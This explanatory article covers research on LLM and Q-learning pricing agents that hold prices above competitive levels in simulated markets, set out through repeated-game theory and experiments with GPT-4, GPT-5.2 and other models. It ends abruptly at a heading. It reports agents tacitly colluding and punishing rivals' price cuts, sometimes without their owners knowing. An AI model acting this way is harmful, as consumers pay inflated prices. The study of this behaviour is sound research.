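# Why AI pricing agents charge high prices: failure to optimise or strategic use of threats

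## How repeated competition can keep prices high

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set a firm's prices. In its newest form, the software is a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and can take instructions and reply in ordinary language. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that Delta and Virgin Atlantic are among the airlines that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. It also describes an experiment in which LLM agents set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. The prices settled above the level that competition between such firms should produce. Economists call such prices supra-competitive.

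Each agent's task is to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. Nobody tells it to go easy on the rival, to retaliate or to avoid a price war, and the two agents interact only through the prices they post.

An AI pricing agent might charge a high price because it hasn't learned that a lower one would earn more. Or it might have worked out that its rival would respond to a price cut by lowering its own price, and that the resulting price war would cost more than the cut brought in. Both explanations can lead to the same price, so the price alone isn't enough to tell them apart. To do that, it helps to know what economic theory predicts for competition in this market, and how the prediction changes when the same firms compete repeatedly.

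### One period of competition

The basic model of price competition goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who published it in 1883. Two firms choose their prices at the same moment, customers look at both and buy, and the firms collect their profits. Most of the experiments on LLM pricing use one particular version of this game. Emilio Calvano and colleagues used it in 2020 to study Q-learning, an older kind of pricing software that works by trial and error, and Fish and colleagues took it over with small changes. If the firms charge p1 and p2, firm 1 sells

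q1 = 100 × exp((2 − p1)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p1)/0.25) + exp((2 − p2)/0.25) + 1]

units, and the formula for firm 2 is the mirror image. Economists call this logit demand. The 2 stands for the quality of each product. The 0.25 measures how different the products are in customers' eyes: the smaller this number, the faster customers switch to whichever firm is cheaper. The lone 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, and the 100 only sets the scale, so that one can think of a hundred customers dividing themselves between firm 1, firm 2 and staying at home. Each unit costs 1 to supply, which makes firm 1's profit (p1 − 1) × q1.

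Take the rival's price as given and ask which price earns the most this period. That price is the firm's best response. Raising the price a little brings in slightly more on every unit still sold, and forfeits the whole margin on the customers who leave. The two effects balance when

(p1 − 1) × (1 − s1) = 0.25,

where s1 is firm 1's share of the hundred customers. Suppose the rival charges 1.925. The condition then gives a best response of about 1.66. If the rival answers with its own best response to 1.66, it charges about 1.55. The reply to that is 1.51, then 1.49, and the steps get smaller and smaller until both firms stand at 1.473. There the process stops, because 1.473 is the best response to itself. This is the Nash price (after the mathematician John Nash), the price at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone. Each firm sells 47.1 units and earns 22.29. (Profits here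 come from unrounded prices and quantities.)

A single owner of both firms would lose sales only when customers stopped buying either product, not when they switched between the two. It would therefore raise prices until the margin times the share of people who buy nothing equals 0.25, which happens at 1.925, the monopoly price. At that price, each product sells 36.5 units and earns 33.75. About 27 customers in a hundred buy nothing, compared with fewer than 6 at the Nash price, and those who still buy pay almost a third more.

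Researchers usually report where a price lies relative to these two benchmarks. The price index is (p − 1.473)/(1.925 − 1.473), which is 0 at the Nash price, 1 at the monopoly price and 0.50 at a price of 1.70. It is above 1 if an agent charges more than the monopoly price and below 0 if it charges less than the Nash price. Changing the currency so that every price and cost is multiplied by ten leaves the benchmarks at 0 and 1.

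In a single period, neither firm has any reason to stick to the monopoly price. The table gives one firm's results for the cases discussed below.

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Units sold | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.29 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.75 |
| Best one-period cut | 1.66 | 1.925 | 62.4 | 41.17 |
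| On the receiving end of that cut | 1.925 | 1.66 | 21.6 | 19.99 |
| Cut all the way to the Nash price | 1.473 | 1.925 | 77.8 | 36.80 |

Undercutting, which the literature calls deviating, raises a firm's profit from 33.75 to 41.17. The rival's profit falls to 19.99, less than it would earn under ordinary competition. So if there is only one period to play, two firms that each maximise profit will both charge 1.473, and an agent that charges 1.92 forgoes 7.42 in profit.

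### What changes when the firms meet again

Now suppose the same two firms set prices every day, and each sees what the other charged. A firm that cuts its price today must consider how its rival will respond. In 1971 the economist James Friedman described the simplest strategy that uses this, now known as a grim trigger. A firm charges the high price as long as everyone has always charged it, but if anyone departs from it, the firm charges the Nash price forever. This is an example of a reward-punishment strategy, a rule that keeps prices high while the rival does and responds to a cut with low prices, so that cutting is unprofitable.

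Whether it pays depends on how patient the firm is. Economists measure patience with a discount factor δ, a number from 0 to 1 that gives the weight of next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm with δ = 0 is myopic and counts only the current period. With δ = 0.95, a profit of 100 is worth 95 now if it arrives next period and 90.25 if it arrives the period after. A profit of x in every period, starting today, is worth x/(1 − δ) in total.

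Put this to work in the standard market. The rival charges 1.925 and follows the grim trigger. A firm that keeps its price at 1.925 earns 33.75 in every period, which is worth

33.75/(1 − δ).

A firm that makes the best possible cut earns 41.17 today and 22.29 in each period from tomorrow on, which is worth

41.17 + δ × 22.29/(1 − δ).

Keeping the price is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiply both by (1 − δ) to clear the fractions:

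33.75 ≥ 41.17 × (1 − δ) + 22.29 × δ

33.75 ≥ 41.17 − 18.88 × δ

δ ≥ 7.42/18.88 ≈ 0.39.

So the cut is profitable only for a firm with a discount factor (δ) below about 0.39, meaning that it values a dollar next period at less than 39 cents today. That would be extraordinarily impatient for a business that changes its prices weekly or daily. At δ = 0.95, the cut gains 7.42 once and loses 33.75 − 22.29 = 11.46 in every later period, and the discounted sum of those losses is about 218.

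With numbers like these, an agent could sustain the monopoly price by threatening one period of punishment instead of a permanent one. Suppose the rival responds to a price cut by charging the Nash price for one period, then returns to the monopoly price. The cut still gains 7.42 but now costs 11.46 × δ in later profit, so it is unprofitable for any firm with a discount factor δ above roughly 0.65.

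Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give a general formula for the grim-trigger threshold with two firms: the profit from cutting minus the profit from cooperating, divided by the profit from cutting minus the profit under punishment. In their model, a firm that cheats can only drop to the Nash price. In the standard market, that cut earns 36.80, while the best cut earns 41.17, so assuming a drop to the Nash price would put the threshold at 0.21 instead of 0.39. A firm that knows its best cut is therefore harder to deter. They also prove that, in their model, the threshold rises with the price the firms are trying to hold. The same is true in the standard market, where moderately high prices are much easier to sustain than the highest ones. If both firms charge 1.70, each earns 30.42, the best cut (to about 1.57) earns 32.14, and a discount factor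 of 0.17 is enough to make cutting unattractive. That price already delivers about 71% of the extra profit that the monopoly price would bring.

The threat of punishment deters a price cut only if the rival might notice it. Keppo and colleagues show that firms need more patience when detection is uncertain. If the chance of detection is one half, the minimum discount factor in the standard market rises from 0.39 to 0.56. Firms also need more patience when punishment is delayed. In a 2022 lecture to MIT students, the economist Glenn Ellison describes the discount factor as the discount between the moment someone cheats and the moment the punishment starts. If a fighter-jet order comes once in fifteen years, a manufacturer that undercuts its competitor faces no punishment for fifteen years, so the discount factor is very small. In the standard market, a firm that could undercut for ten periods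 before the rival reacted would need a discount factor of about 0.91 per period to resist doing so. In most LLM experiments, each agent sees the other's price straight after each period, which is about as favourable to punishment as a market can be.

### Threats worth believing

A threat deters only if the rival has reason to expect the firm to carry it out. Reverting to the Nash price is credible because that price is by definition the best reply to itself. Once both firms charge 1.473, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, so neither has a reason to end the punishment.

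A harsher threat may not be credible. Suppose a firm threatens to answer any price cut by selling at cost, 1.00, forever, and that both firms would then sell at cost and earn nothing. But a firm whose rival charges 1.00 can earn about 6.9 per period by charging 1.32, so the firm that made the threat would be tempted not to carry it out. An attentive rival would expect this and take the threat less seriously.

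In the 1980s, Dilip Abreu showed how firms can use punishments tougher than Nash pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) summarises his solution as a scheme in which any departure, including a departure from the punishment itself, restarts a calibrated punishment phase, so a firm that fails to punish is itself punished. According to the paper, all such schemes respond to departures from a particular path of prices, the response makes departing unprofitable, and carrying out the response is in the punisher's own interest given the scheme. A pricing agent that merely happens to lower its price after a rival does may fall well short of this standard.

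Edward Green and Robert Porter showed in 1984 that when firms can't see each other's prices and observe only their own sales, they must sometimes start price wars to keep prices high in the long run, even though nobody has cheated. A firm with poor sales can't tell whether demand was weak or its rival secretly cut prices. If firms always assumed weak demand, secret discounts would be profitable. Ellison concludes that a price war can be a sign that a cartel is working well. A market with visible prices and a fully effective threat may never have a price war, because nobody tests the threat. A researcher who looks only at that market's price record will see two constant prices and no evidence of the threat.

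### Why the theory does not predict the price

The calculation above shows only that firms that care about the future can sustain the monopoly price. It does not show that this is why the agents' prices are high, even though their instructions tell them to care about the future.

Charging the Nash price in every period, whatever happened before, is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, however patient the firms are. If the rival is going to charge 1.473 regardless, a firm can do no better than charge 1.473 too. Other equilibria lie in between, at prices the firms could defend with the same threat. The general result is called the folk theorem because economists knew it informally before anyone wrote it down; Keppo and colleagues cite the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986. Roughly, if players are patient enough, a repeated game has equilibria that yield almost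 any division of profits in which each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. The theorem does not predict which of these equilibria two particular firms will reach, or show how two firms that never communicate would settle on the same one.

Ellison illustrates this with a simpler market in which the products are identical and the firm with the lowest price gets every customer, so the Nash price equals cost. With N firms, each gets 1/N of the monopoly profit by cooperating, while a firm that slightly undercuts the others gets the whole monopoly profit for one period and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds when the discount factor δ is at least 1 − 1/N, which is one half for two firms and 0.99 for a hundred. Ellison considers 0.99 reasonable for a period of a month or less, so the model implies that a hundred firms could collude perfectly even if they took a month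 to notice each other's price changes. He does not believe that this typically happens, and tells his students that the model is "just giving the wrong answer" numerically.

The result also depends on the firms not knowing which period will be the last. If both know that period 300 is the last, no threat can restrain them in that period, so both charge the Nash price. Nothing they do in period 299 can then affect period 300, so they charge the Nash price in period 299 too, and so on back to the start. This argument does not apply to a game that might end after any period, because the chance of its ending works like extra discounting. For this reason, the agents in Keppo and colleagues' study do not know how many periods remain.

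A high price therefore can't show by itself that agents are using threats. The theory of punishment is consistent with two agents charging 1.80, but it is also consistent with them charging 1.473, and two agents that charged 1.80 out of confusion would look the same from outside. Telling strategy from confusion requires evidence of how the agents arrived at the price.

### Two explanations of the same price

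The first explanation is optimisation failure, in which the agent charges a high price because it does not find, try or correctly value a more profitable action. In the standard market, for example, an agent might keep charging 1.92 and never learn that 1.66 would have earned it 41 instead of 34. It may never have tried a price that low, or it may have tried one while the rival was also changing its price and drawn the wrong conclusion. It may also have settled on a round number early and kept it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso defend an explanation of this type for Q-learning. They conclude that high prices persist because the agents never try the departures that would increase their profits, not because departing would be unprofitable.

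The rival explanation is that the agent acts strategically, keeping its price high because of what would happen later if it charged less. This explanation contains three claims that people often treat as one, and the evidence can be good for one claim but poor for another.

An agent is *deterred* if it keeps its price high because it expects its rival to punish cuts. A deterred agent may or may not retaliate if the rival cuts first.

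*The agent enforces.* If the rival cuts its price, the agent's response makes the cut unprofitable. The response need not come from a plan, because Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, count it as enforcement whatever rule produces it. The simplest such rule is to repeat the rival's last price. Suppose a firm in the standard market faces a rival that follows this rule. The firm cuts its price to 1.66 for one period, then returns to the monopoly price of 1.925. It earns 41.17 in the first period. In the second, the rival charges 1.66 while the firm charges 1.925, and the firm earns 19.99. Its total is 61.16, compared with the 67.50 it would have earned by staying at 1.925 for both periods.

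*The agent understands.* It acts on an expectation of how the rival would react later, including to actions nobody has taken. This requires more than deterrence, since an agent could learn to avoid price cuts simply because they went badly in training. An agent with strategic understanding would adjust when circumstances changed. For instance, it would see less reason to avoid price cuts if the rival could not observe its price or if only the current period counted.

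The fear of punishment can deter a pricing agent from cutting its price even when its rival would not punish a cut. Tran and Yu trained a small language model against a rival that copied its last price, and the model learned to keep its price high. When they then set two copies of it against each other, both charged high prices, but neither responded when the other cut its price. Other copies, trained against a rival that kept cheating, charged the same prices and earned almost the same profits, yet some of these did respond to cuts and made them unprofitable. Prices and profits therefore did not reveal which pairs would punish a cut.

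The example also shows that error and strategy can overlap. When two deterred agents face each other, either could cut its price without retaliation, so both are missing a more profitable action. In one sense this is a failure to optimise, but it comes from a mistaken belief about the rival. In an ordinary optimisation failure, such as never discovering the profit available at 1.66, the agent is wrong about its customers. Whether forgoing a cut is a mistake therefore depends on how the rival would actually have responded, which can't be worked out from the demand formula.

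Fish and colleagues give more weight to belief. They write that reward-punishment strategies keep prices up only if agents believe that a price war will follow a cut, so they ask whether their agents "reason" (their quotation marks) that the opponent is using such a strategy. Tran and Yu emphasise enforcement, arguing that punishing cheaters sustains a cartel. Both positions are defensible, but they call for different experiments. A test of belief has to change what an agent expects and check whether its price moves, while a test of enforcement has to make one agent cut its price and observe how the other responds.

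The right remedy for high prices depends on whether agents are misreading demand or punishing each other's price cuts. Keppo and colleagues argue that the distinction largely does not matter for competition policy, because high prices hurt consumers either way and the authorities pursue human cartels for their conduct without first establishing how the executives reasoned. They are surely right about the size of the harm. But an agent that misreads demand loses its own firm money, so the firm has every reason to replace the model, reword its instructions or let it try more prices, and competition would tend to return as the software improved. If agents punish each other's cuts, neither firm gains by fixing anything on its own, and a more capable agent might keep the price high more reliably. Measures that make cuts harder to detect, such as limits on sharing price data, would make this punishment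 harder but do little about misread demand.

Tran and Yu agree that high prices enforced by a cartel need a different remedy from high prices caused by sellers misreading the market, but they add that the distinction is less clear for software than for people. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, following a rule it had written down for itself. It largely stopped when they changed the one sentence instructing it to value future profit.

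## What language models do when they set prices

Tran and Yu tested GPT-5.2 in a set-up that Fish and colleagues first used in late 2023, when they put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of two competing firms. Fish and colleagues released the first version of their study in January 2024, and the version of 20 August 2026 adds runs with GPT-5.2. Several later studies copy the design with small changes, so much of what researchers know about LLM pricing depends on its details.

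### One period of the experiment

A run lasts 300 periods in the standard market. In each period, a program sends a prompt to each firm's agent, extracts the price from each reply, and calculates sales and profits from the demand formula. An LLM keeps no memory between calls, so an agent's only information about the run is what its prompt contains.

The prompt begins with a few sentences describing the task. It then gives the cost of a unit and a price ceiling, worded in the standard currency as "No customer would pay more than $4.51." Fish and colleagues added the ceiling to deter the model from setting very high prices. They set it at 2.34 times the monopoly price, a factor they drew at random. Next, the prompt gives two text files that the agent wrote in the previous period, one for plans and one for insights. It ends with the market record for up to 100 past periods, which lists both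 firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit.

The agent must reply with its observations, new text for both files and a price. The new text overwrites the old, so the agent loses any lesson it doesn't copy forward. If a reply doesn't fit the template, the program prompts the agent again. Such checks are useful, since GPT-4 tried to set its price to the letter C in an early trial in 2023, according to an April 2025 talk by Fish and colleagues.

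The prompt leaves out the demand formula, the rival's sales and profit, and the length of the run. The argument that cooperation breaks down when agents reason backward from the last period doesn't apply, because the agents don't know which period is last. The prompt also omits that the rival is a computer program, and that it is the same program as the agent.

Fish and colleagues also vary the scale of prices, because an LLM might treat $1.50 and $15 differently. Prices are in the standard unit in a third of the runs, 3.2 times as large in another third, and ten times as large in the rest. They divide each run's results by its scale factor before comparing them.

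They also print some of the prompts. In one sample, an agent about to make its tenth decision had this record in front of it. (The task description in this sample told the agent to watch the competitor's pricing closely.)

| Period | Own price | Rival's price | Units sold | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.07 | 44.04 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 21.19 | 21.19 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 13.50 |
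| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.54 | 52.90 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 74.78 | 48.60 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.53 | 24.76 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.89 | 31.25 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.23 | 33.35 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.83 | 32.66 |

After erratic early pricing, the two firms reached the same price within eight periods, and by the ninth their price index was 0.72. In its insights file, the agent recommended charging 0.25 to 0.50 less than the competitor, although its two most profitable periods, 4 and 5, came from larger gaps of 0.75 and 0.60. Yet in period 9 it charged only 0.05 less than the competitor's previous price, so an agent's notes do not always predict what it will charge.

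### Two ways of wording the task

Fish and colleagues wrote two main versions of the opening text, which they call P1 and P2. Both tell the agent that its top priority is to "maximize the user's profit in the long run" and ask it to explore many pricing strategies. They differ in the last few lines.

P1 repeats the goal and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encourages "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and states that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also includes an instruction not to settle on a strategy until the agent is confident that no other strategy earns more.

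P2 draws attention to the fact that pricing below a competitor typically sells more, but this is not new information to the agents. Fish and colleagues asked agents with no market history whether undercutting typically sells more, and agents with either prompt answered yes in 20 out of 20 tries.

### GPT-4's prices, 2023–24

Fish and colleagues used the June 2023 release of GPT-4 in their main experiment because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. They ran 21 markets with P1 agents and 21 with P2 agents between December 2023 and January 2024, and averaged prices and profits over the last 50 periods of each run.

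Both prompts led to prices above the Nash price. P2 agents charged an average of 1.69, a price index of 0.48, and earned 28.62 per period, compared with a Nash profit of 22.29 and a monopoly profit of 33.75. P1 agents typically charged much more, and their profits came close to the monopoly level. The difference in price between the two prompts is statistically significant (p < 0.00001). The difference in profit is also significant at the 5% level, though the evidence for it is weaker.

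Some P1 agents charged even more than the monopoly price. They could still earn nearly the maximum profit because profit changes very little around its peak. For example, if both firms in the standard market charge 2.05, each earns 32.6, only about 3% less than at 1.925. An agent that learns only from its profits therefore gets little evidence that its price is too high, provided its rival's price is equally high.

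Speed affects whether firms would use such agents. Q-learning needs long training before it produces high prices, and a firm would lose money on the mistakes made along the way. GPT-4 reached high prices within 300 periods without any training on the market. The owner may also not realise what the agent is doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not, and nothing in P1 appears to invite overcharging.

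### GPT-5.2 in 2026

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its prices are best treated as historical evidence. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, with reasoning effort set to "high". They again ran 21 markets of 300 periods each.

The mean price over the last 50 periods was 1.79 (median 1.72), and the mean profit was 27.19 (median 29.19). Fish and colleagues describe average price and average profit as about halfway between Nash and monopoly. That is a fair description of profit, where the mean covers 43% of the distance. On the price index, however, the mean is 0.70, and only the median, 0.55, is near the middle.

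Two firms that both charged the mean price of 1.79 in every period would earn about 32.5 each, well above the mean profit of 27.19. The averages must therefore combine markets with quite different prices, or markets in which one firm charged much more than the other.

Tran and Yu found a wide spread of this kind when they ran the same protocol with GPT-5.2 and P1. Of their eight sessions, two reached cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, one produced lopsided results for the two firms, and two settled at low prices. In the other two, prices were still falling when the session stopped at period 100. The mean profit was only 1.14 times the Nash profit and not statistically distinguishable from it, although the mean price index of 1.23 would, taken alone, suggest a very successful cartel. With only eight sessions, each a third as long as the originals, the study doesn't overturn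 the February result. It does show that it is risky to predict from the average what any one pair of GPT-5.2 agents will charge.

Whether prices end up high also depends on the model. Under the same protocol, prices stayed near the Nash price in Tran and Yu's sessions with gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. The smaller model had a price index of 0.13 in the standard currency. Fish and colleagues report that, in their follow-up study, models from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series also set high prices, to varying degrees.

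### Noise, unequal firms and mixed prompts

Real markets are less tidy than the standard one, and Fish and colleagues tried several complications with GPT-4 in early 2024.

One variation made demand noisy. In each period the researchers drew the appeal of buying nothing at random from three values, and they warned the agents that "the same price might earn different profits on different days". Across 21 runs per prompt, prices and profits stayed above the Nash level, and P1 agents again charged more than P2 agents. However, the noise was mild. If two firms both charged 1.80, each would sell between 39.2 and 42.2 units, compared with 40.8 without noise. The agents could also still see each other's prices. The experiment therefore didn't test Green and Porter's theory, in which price wars occur because firms can't tell whether weak sales come from low demand or a rival's secret discount.

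They then raised the quality of one firm's product from 2 to 2.75 and left the other's at 2. Differences like this often make it harder for human firms to agree on a price, because no single price is obviously right for both. But in 12 runs per prompt with GPT-4 setting the prices, both firms still charged and earned more than in the corresponding one-period Nash equilibrium. As expected, the firm with the better product had the higher price and profit.

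In one variation, a firm given P1 competed against a rival given P2. Both still charged supra-competitive prices, but the P2 agent's price was lower and closer to the best response, and it earned more than the P1 agent. The P1 agent charged less than P1 agents do when they face each other.

A firm that cared only about today's profit would also have lowered its price in the P1 agent's position, because in the standard market a firm's most profitable price falls when its rival charges less. The agent's lower price therefore does not by itself show that it was punishing its rival.

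The P2 agent earned more than the rival it was undercutting, but to choose a prompt, its owner would need to know whether it also earned more than it would have with P1. Two P1 agents facing each other make close to the monopoly profit, which is hard to exceed.

In their 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues said that prices also stayed high when an LLM competed against a Q-learning algorithm. High prices therefore don't require identical agents, although most of the evidence comes from pairs of identical agents.

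### How the agent receives its information

In all these variations, the model reads a raw list of past prices, including the rival's, and names one price each period. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with one in which a program calls the model only once every 25 periods and shows it a summary of how profitable its past prices have been. The model then assigns a probability to each price on a list, and the program uses those probabilities to draw prices at random until the next call.

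They tested both in the harsher kind of market that Ellison describes, with identical products and a Nash price close to cost. Pairs of agents with the original arrangement could still hold prices well above the competitive level, but with the alternative, prices drifted down towards it. Bichler and colleagues explain that each failed attempt at a high price moved some probability to lower prices.

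A third pattern appeared when agents with different kinds of interface competed. An agent that saw the full record set a high price, and a rival that couldn't see this price learned from its own profits how high it could set its own while still undercutting the first agent. Sometimes the first agent briefly cut its price to win customers, or raised it back to the ceiling. Neither firm's price was stable, but both could stay above cost.

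The two arrangements differ in how often the model decides, what it sees and what it must produce. A raw record of the rival's prices gives an agent the information it needs to detect a price cut and respond to it, but the agent could also copy the numbers without understanding them. Removing the record could lower prices in either case.

### Auctions and divided markets

Fish and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a buyer. Two bidders repeatedly compete for an item that both know is worth v to each of them. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid, and a coin toss decides ties. If the game is played only once, it has an equilibrium in which both bid v and neither makes a profit. Bidding much less than v is the buyer's equivalent of charging a high price, since the seller receives less.

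The auction experiments also compared two prompts. Prompt A1 included a reminder that "lower bids will lead to lower payments", and prompt A2 included a reminder that higher bids win more often. Both statements are true in every auction of this kind. In 12 runs with each prompt, A2 agents bid approximately the full value, v, and made an average profit of 0.006v. A1 agents often bid well below v and made 0.115v each, so the winning bid averaged about 0.77v.

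Agents gain more by outbidding a rival in this auction than by undercutting one in the pricing game. Suppose the item is worth $1 and both bidders offer 77 cents. Each wins half the time, for an average profit of 11.5 cents. A bidder that offers 78 cents wins for certain and makes 22 cents, nearly twice as much. In the pricing game, the best cut from the monopoly price raises profit by only 22%. The auction agents also learn after each round what bid won or would have been enough to win, so they don't have to work out an unknown demand curve. This makes it a little harder to blame their low bids on missing information. But they may have bid low simply because a prompt described the benefits of doing so.

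Firms can also avoid competition by dividing the market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two agents, each running a firm, choose how much to make of two products, A and B, instead of setting prices. The price of each product was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the two firms' combined output of that product. In the main version, one firm could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while the other could make A for 50 and B for 40. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In each round they saw the previous 15 rounds, and they kept plans and insights as in the pricing experiment.

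If each firm maximised its current profit, taking the other's output as given, it would make about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products would sell for 63.3, and each firm would earn about 1,444 per round. If the firms instead split the market, each making 60 units of only its lower-cost product, the price would be 70 and each would earn 1,800 per round.

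In the run that Lin and colleagues present as typical, two GPT-4.1 agents divided the market completely, so that each product had a single seller. Consumer surplus (what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they pay) was 73% of its level under ordinary competition. A perfect split at monopoly prices would have reduced it to 67%. The agents still specialised when the costs were 49 and 50, a difference of only 2%. Many of the six models in the study, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

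Lin and colleagues give most weight to the finding that agents did not return to a market once they had left it. With the market fully split, a firm that returned to the other's market by making 20 units of its product would earn an extra 200 in that round. But if the other firm did the same in response and both went back to ordinary competition, each would lose about 356 in every later round. Lin and colleagues argue that the agents stayed away because they implicitly understood that returning would provoke retaliation. Some of the agents' notes support this. One GPT-4.1 agent reminded itself to look out for "sudden retaliation/expansion" by its competitor.

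Other evidence in the study suggests that agents may have specialised for reasons other than fear of a rival. The prompt said that producing none of a product might be justified, especially when its costs were high, so specialising in the product that was cheaper to make was an obvious idea anyway. Another GPT-4.1 note cited low prices as the reason for leaving a market. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent that had withdrawn from one market wrote that going back now looked profitable. An agent that never returned to a market because it had found a comfortable speciality and stopped experimenting would have the same record as one that stayed away because it feared the consequences.

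### One price, two readings

The agent in the sample market faced the same problem before period 10. Both firms had just charged 1.80 and earned 32.7 each. If the rival stayed at 1.80, a cut to about 1.61 would have raised the agent's profit to 36.4. If the agent had kept its price at 1.80, its profit would have been the same whatever its reason. It might have done so because nothing in its record showed what 1.61 would earn against a rival at 1.80, or equally because it expected the rival to follow it down, since the rival's price had fallen in each of the last five periods.

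P1's higher prices are just as ambiguous. An instruction not to "undermine profitability" could discourage an agent from trying low prices, so it never learns how profitable they are. It could also draw the agent's attention to the long-run cost of provoking a rival. P2 encourages risky experiments and mentions the benefits of undercutting, so it counters both tendencies. Comparing the prompts therefore shows that wording affects prices, but not which tendency it changed.

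Prices above the monopoly level are more informative, because fear of a price war can't fully account for them. Two firms charging 2.05 would both earn more if they both charged 1.925, and neither would need to threaten the other to make that change. So the pricing of some P1 agents was at least partly a mistake. This doesn't rule out strategy, because an agent can misjudge the best collusive price and still be right that a cut would start a price war.

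Fish and colleagues call their main result "autonomous algorithmic collusion", a term they define broadly to cover any supra-competitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. The price data are enough to establish collusion in that sense. Tran and Yu use "collusion" only for prices that firms enforce by punishing cheats, and the same data don't show whether the agents did this. Telling error from strategy would require knowing whether the agent had tried a lower price, how it expected its rival to respond, and how the rival would actually have responded, none of which can be learned from an average price over the last 50 periods.

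## The view that high prices are a failure to optimise

Most of the arguments for the optimisation-failure view come from a dispute among economists over why Q-learning agents charge high prices, which began before LLMs were used to set prices. A Q-learning agent's whole strategy is a table of numbers, so researchers can look up what the agent would do in any situation and calculate what a better strategy would have earned. This is much harder with GPT-5.2.

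In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had Q-learning firms compete by choosing how much to produce. The firms produced less than in the one-period Nash equilibrium, which raised the price. They produced even less when the algorithms were myopic and had no memory of past play, although such algorithms can't punish a rival and wouldn't be deterred by punishment. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues suspected that these firms had failed to learn the best strategy, and tested whether the same was true of Q-learning firms that set prices.

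### How Q-learning chooses a price

In their version of the standard market, each agent picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembers only the last pair of prices. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, or states. For each state, the agent's table holds a value for each of the 15 prices, so there are 3,375 values in all. A value is an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price now and pricing as well as possible afterwards. After each period, the agent updates a single entry:

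new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, p′)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, p is the price it charged, π is the profit it earned, and s′ is the state that followed. The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, determines how far one period's experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ is 0.95. The final term is the highest value in the table for the new state.

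The profits in this example come from the standard market, but the table values are invented. Suppose both firms charged the monopoly price last period. The agent values charging it again at 675, the discounted value of earning 33.75 per period forever. It now tries a price of 1.66, which it had valued at 660, and earns 41.17. If the highest value in the new state is 640, the bracket comes to 41.17 + 0.95 × 640 = 649.2. The entry for 1.66 then moves from 660 to 658.4, so the agent still prefers the monopoly price.

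Whether the agent is right to keep its price depends on whether the 640 is accurate. The figure may be low because the rival responds to price cuts with low prices, in which case the agent has learned that cutting doesn't pay. Or it may be left over from early training, when both agents priced at random. If the true value is 680, the bracket would be 687.2, and the agent would be wrong to keep its price.

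The agent can correct such errors only by trying those prices. In period t, it picks a price at random with probability exp(−βt) and otherwise charges the price with the highest value. With β at 4 × 10⁻⁶, as in the main experiment, that probability is about 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. On average, the agent visits each entry about 20 times through random choice alone.

### The case for punishment

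Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, ending each one once neither agent's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. The agents' average profit ended up 85% of the way from the Nash profit to the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 other combinations of learning rate and exploration, the figure was between 70% and 90%.

To rule out a failure to learn, the study removed the agents' memory, which makes punishment impossible. Profits fell to little more than the coarse price list would produce by itself. The study also made the agents less patient. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, of which the price list could account for about 12 points. The gain rose slightly at even lower discount factors, contrary to the theory. The study attributes this to a side effect of the update rule, in which the discount factor also affects how fast new information replaces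 old.

In their best-known experiment, they forced one agent to cut its price to the best response for a single period, then let both agents follow their tables again. The rival cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival went down to about 1.54, however deep the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first agent's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

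Two details of the response persuaded them that it was punishment. First, the agent that had been made to cut its price kept it low after regaining control, even though the rival's last price was still high, so it seemed to anticipate the rival's reaction. Second, after a small cut, both prices fell further than the cut itself. They argue that a system returning mechanically to its resting point would not overshoot like this.

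They also checked each agent's final strategy against its rival's. In about half the sessions, both agents were playing a best response along the path that prices actually took, and on average the agents gave up only 0.2% of their profit. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) supports the same reading. Its agents, in a simpler market, also learned to punish price cuts. The most successful agents used a rule called win-stay lose-shift. With two possible prices, an agent following this rule charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise.

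### How an agent can miss a profitable cut

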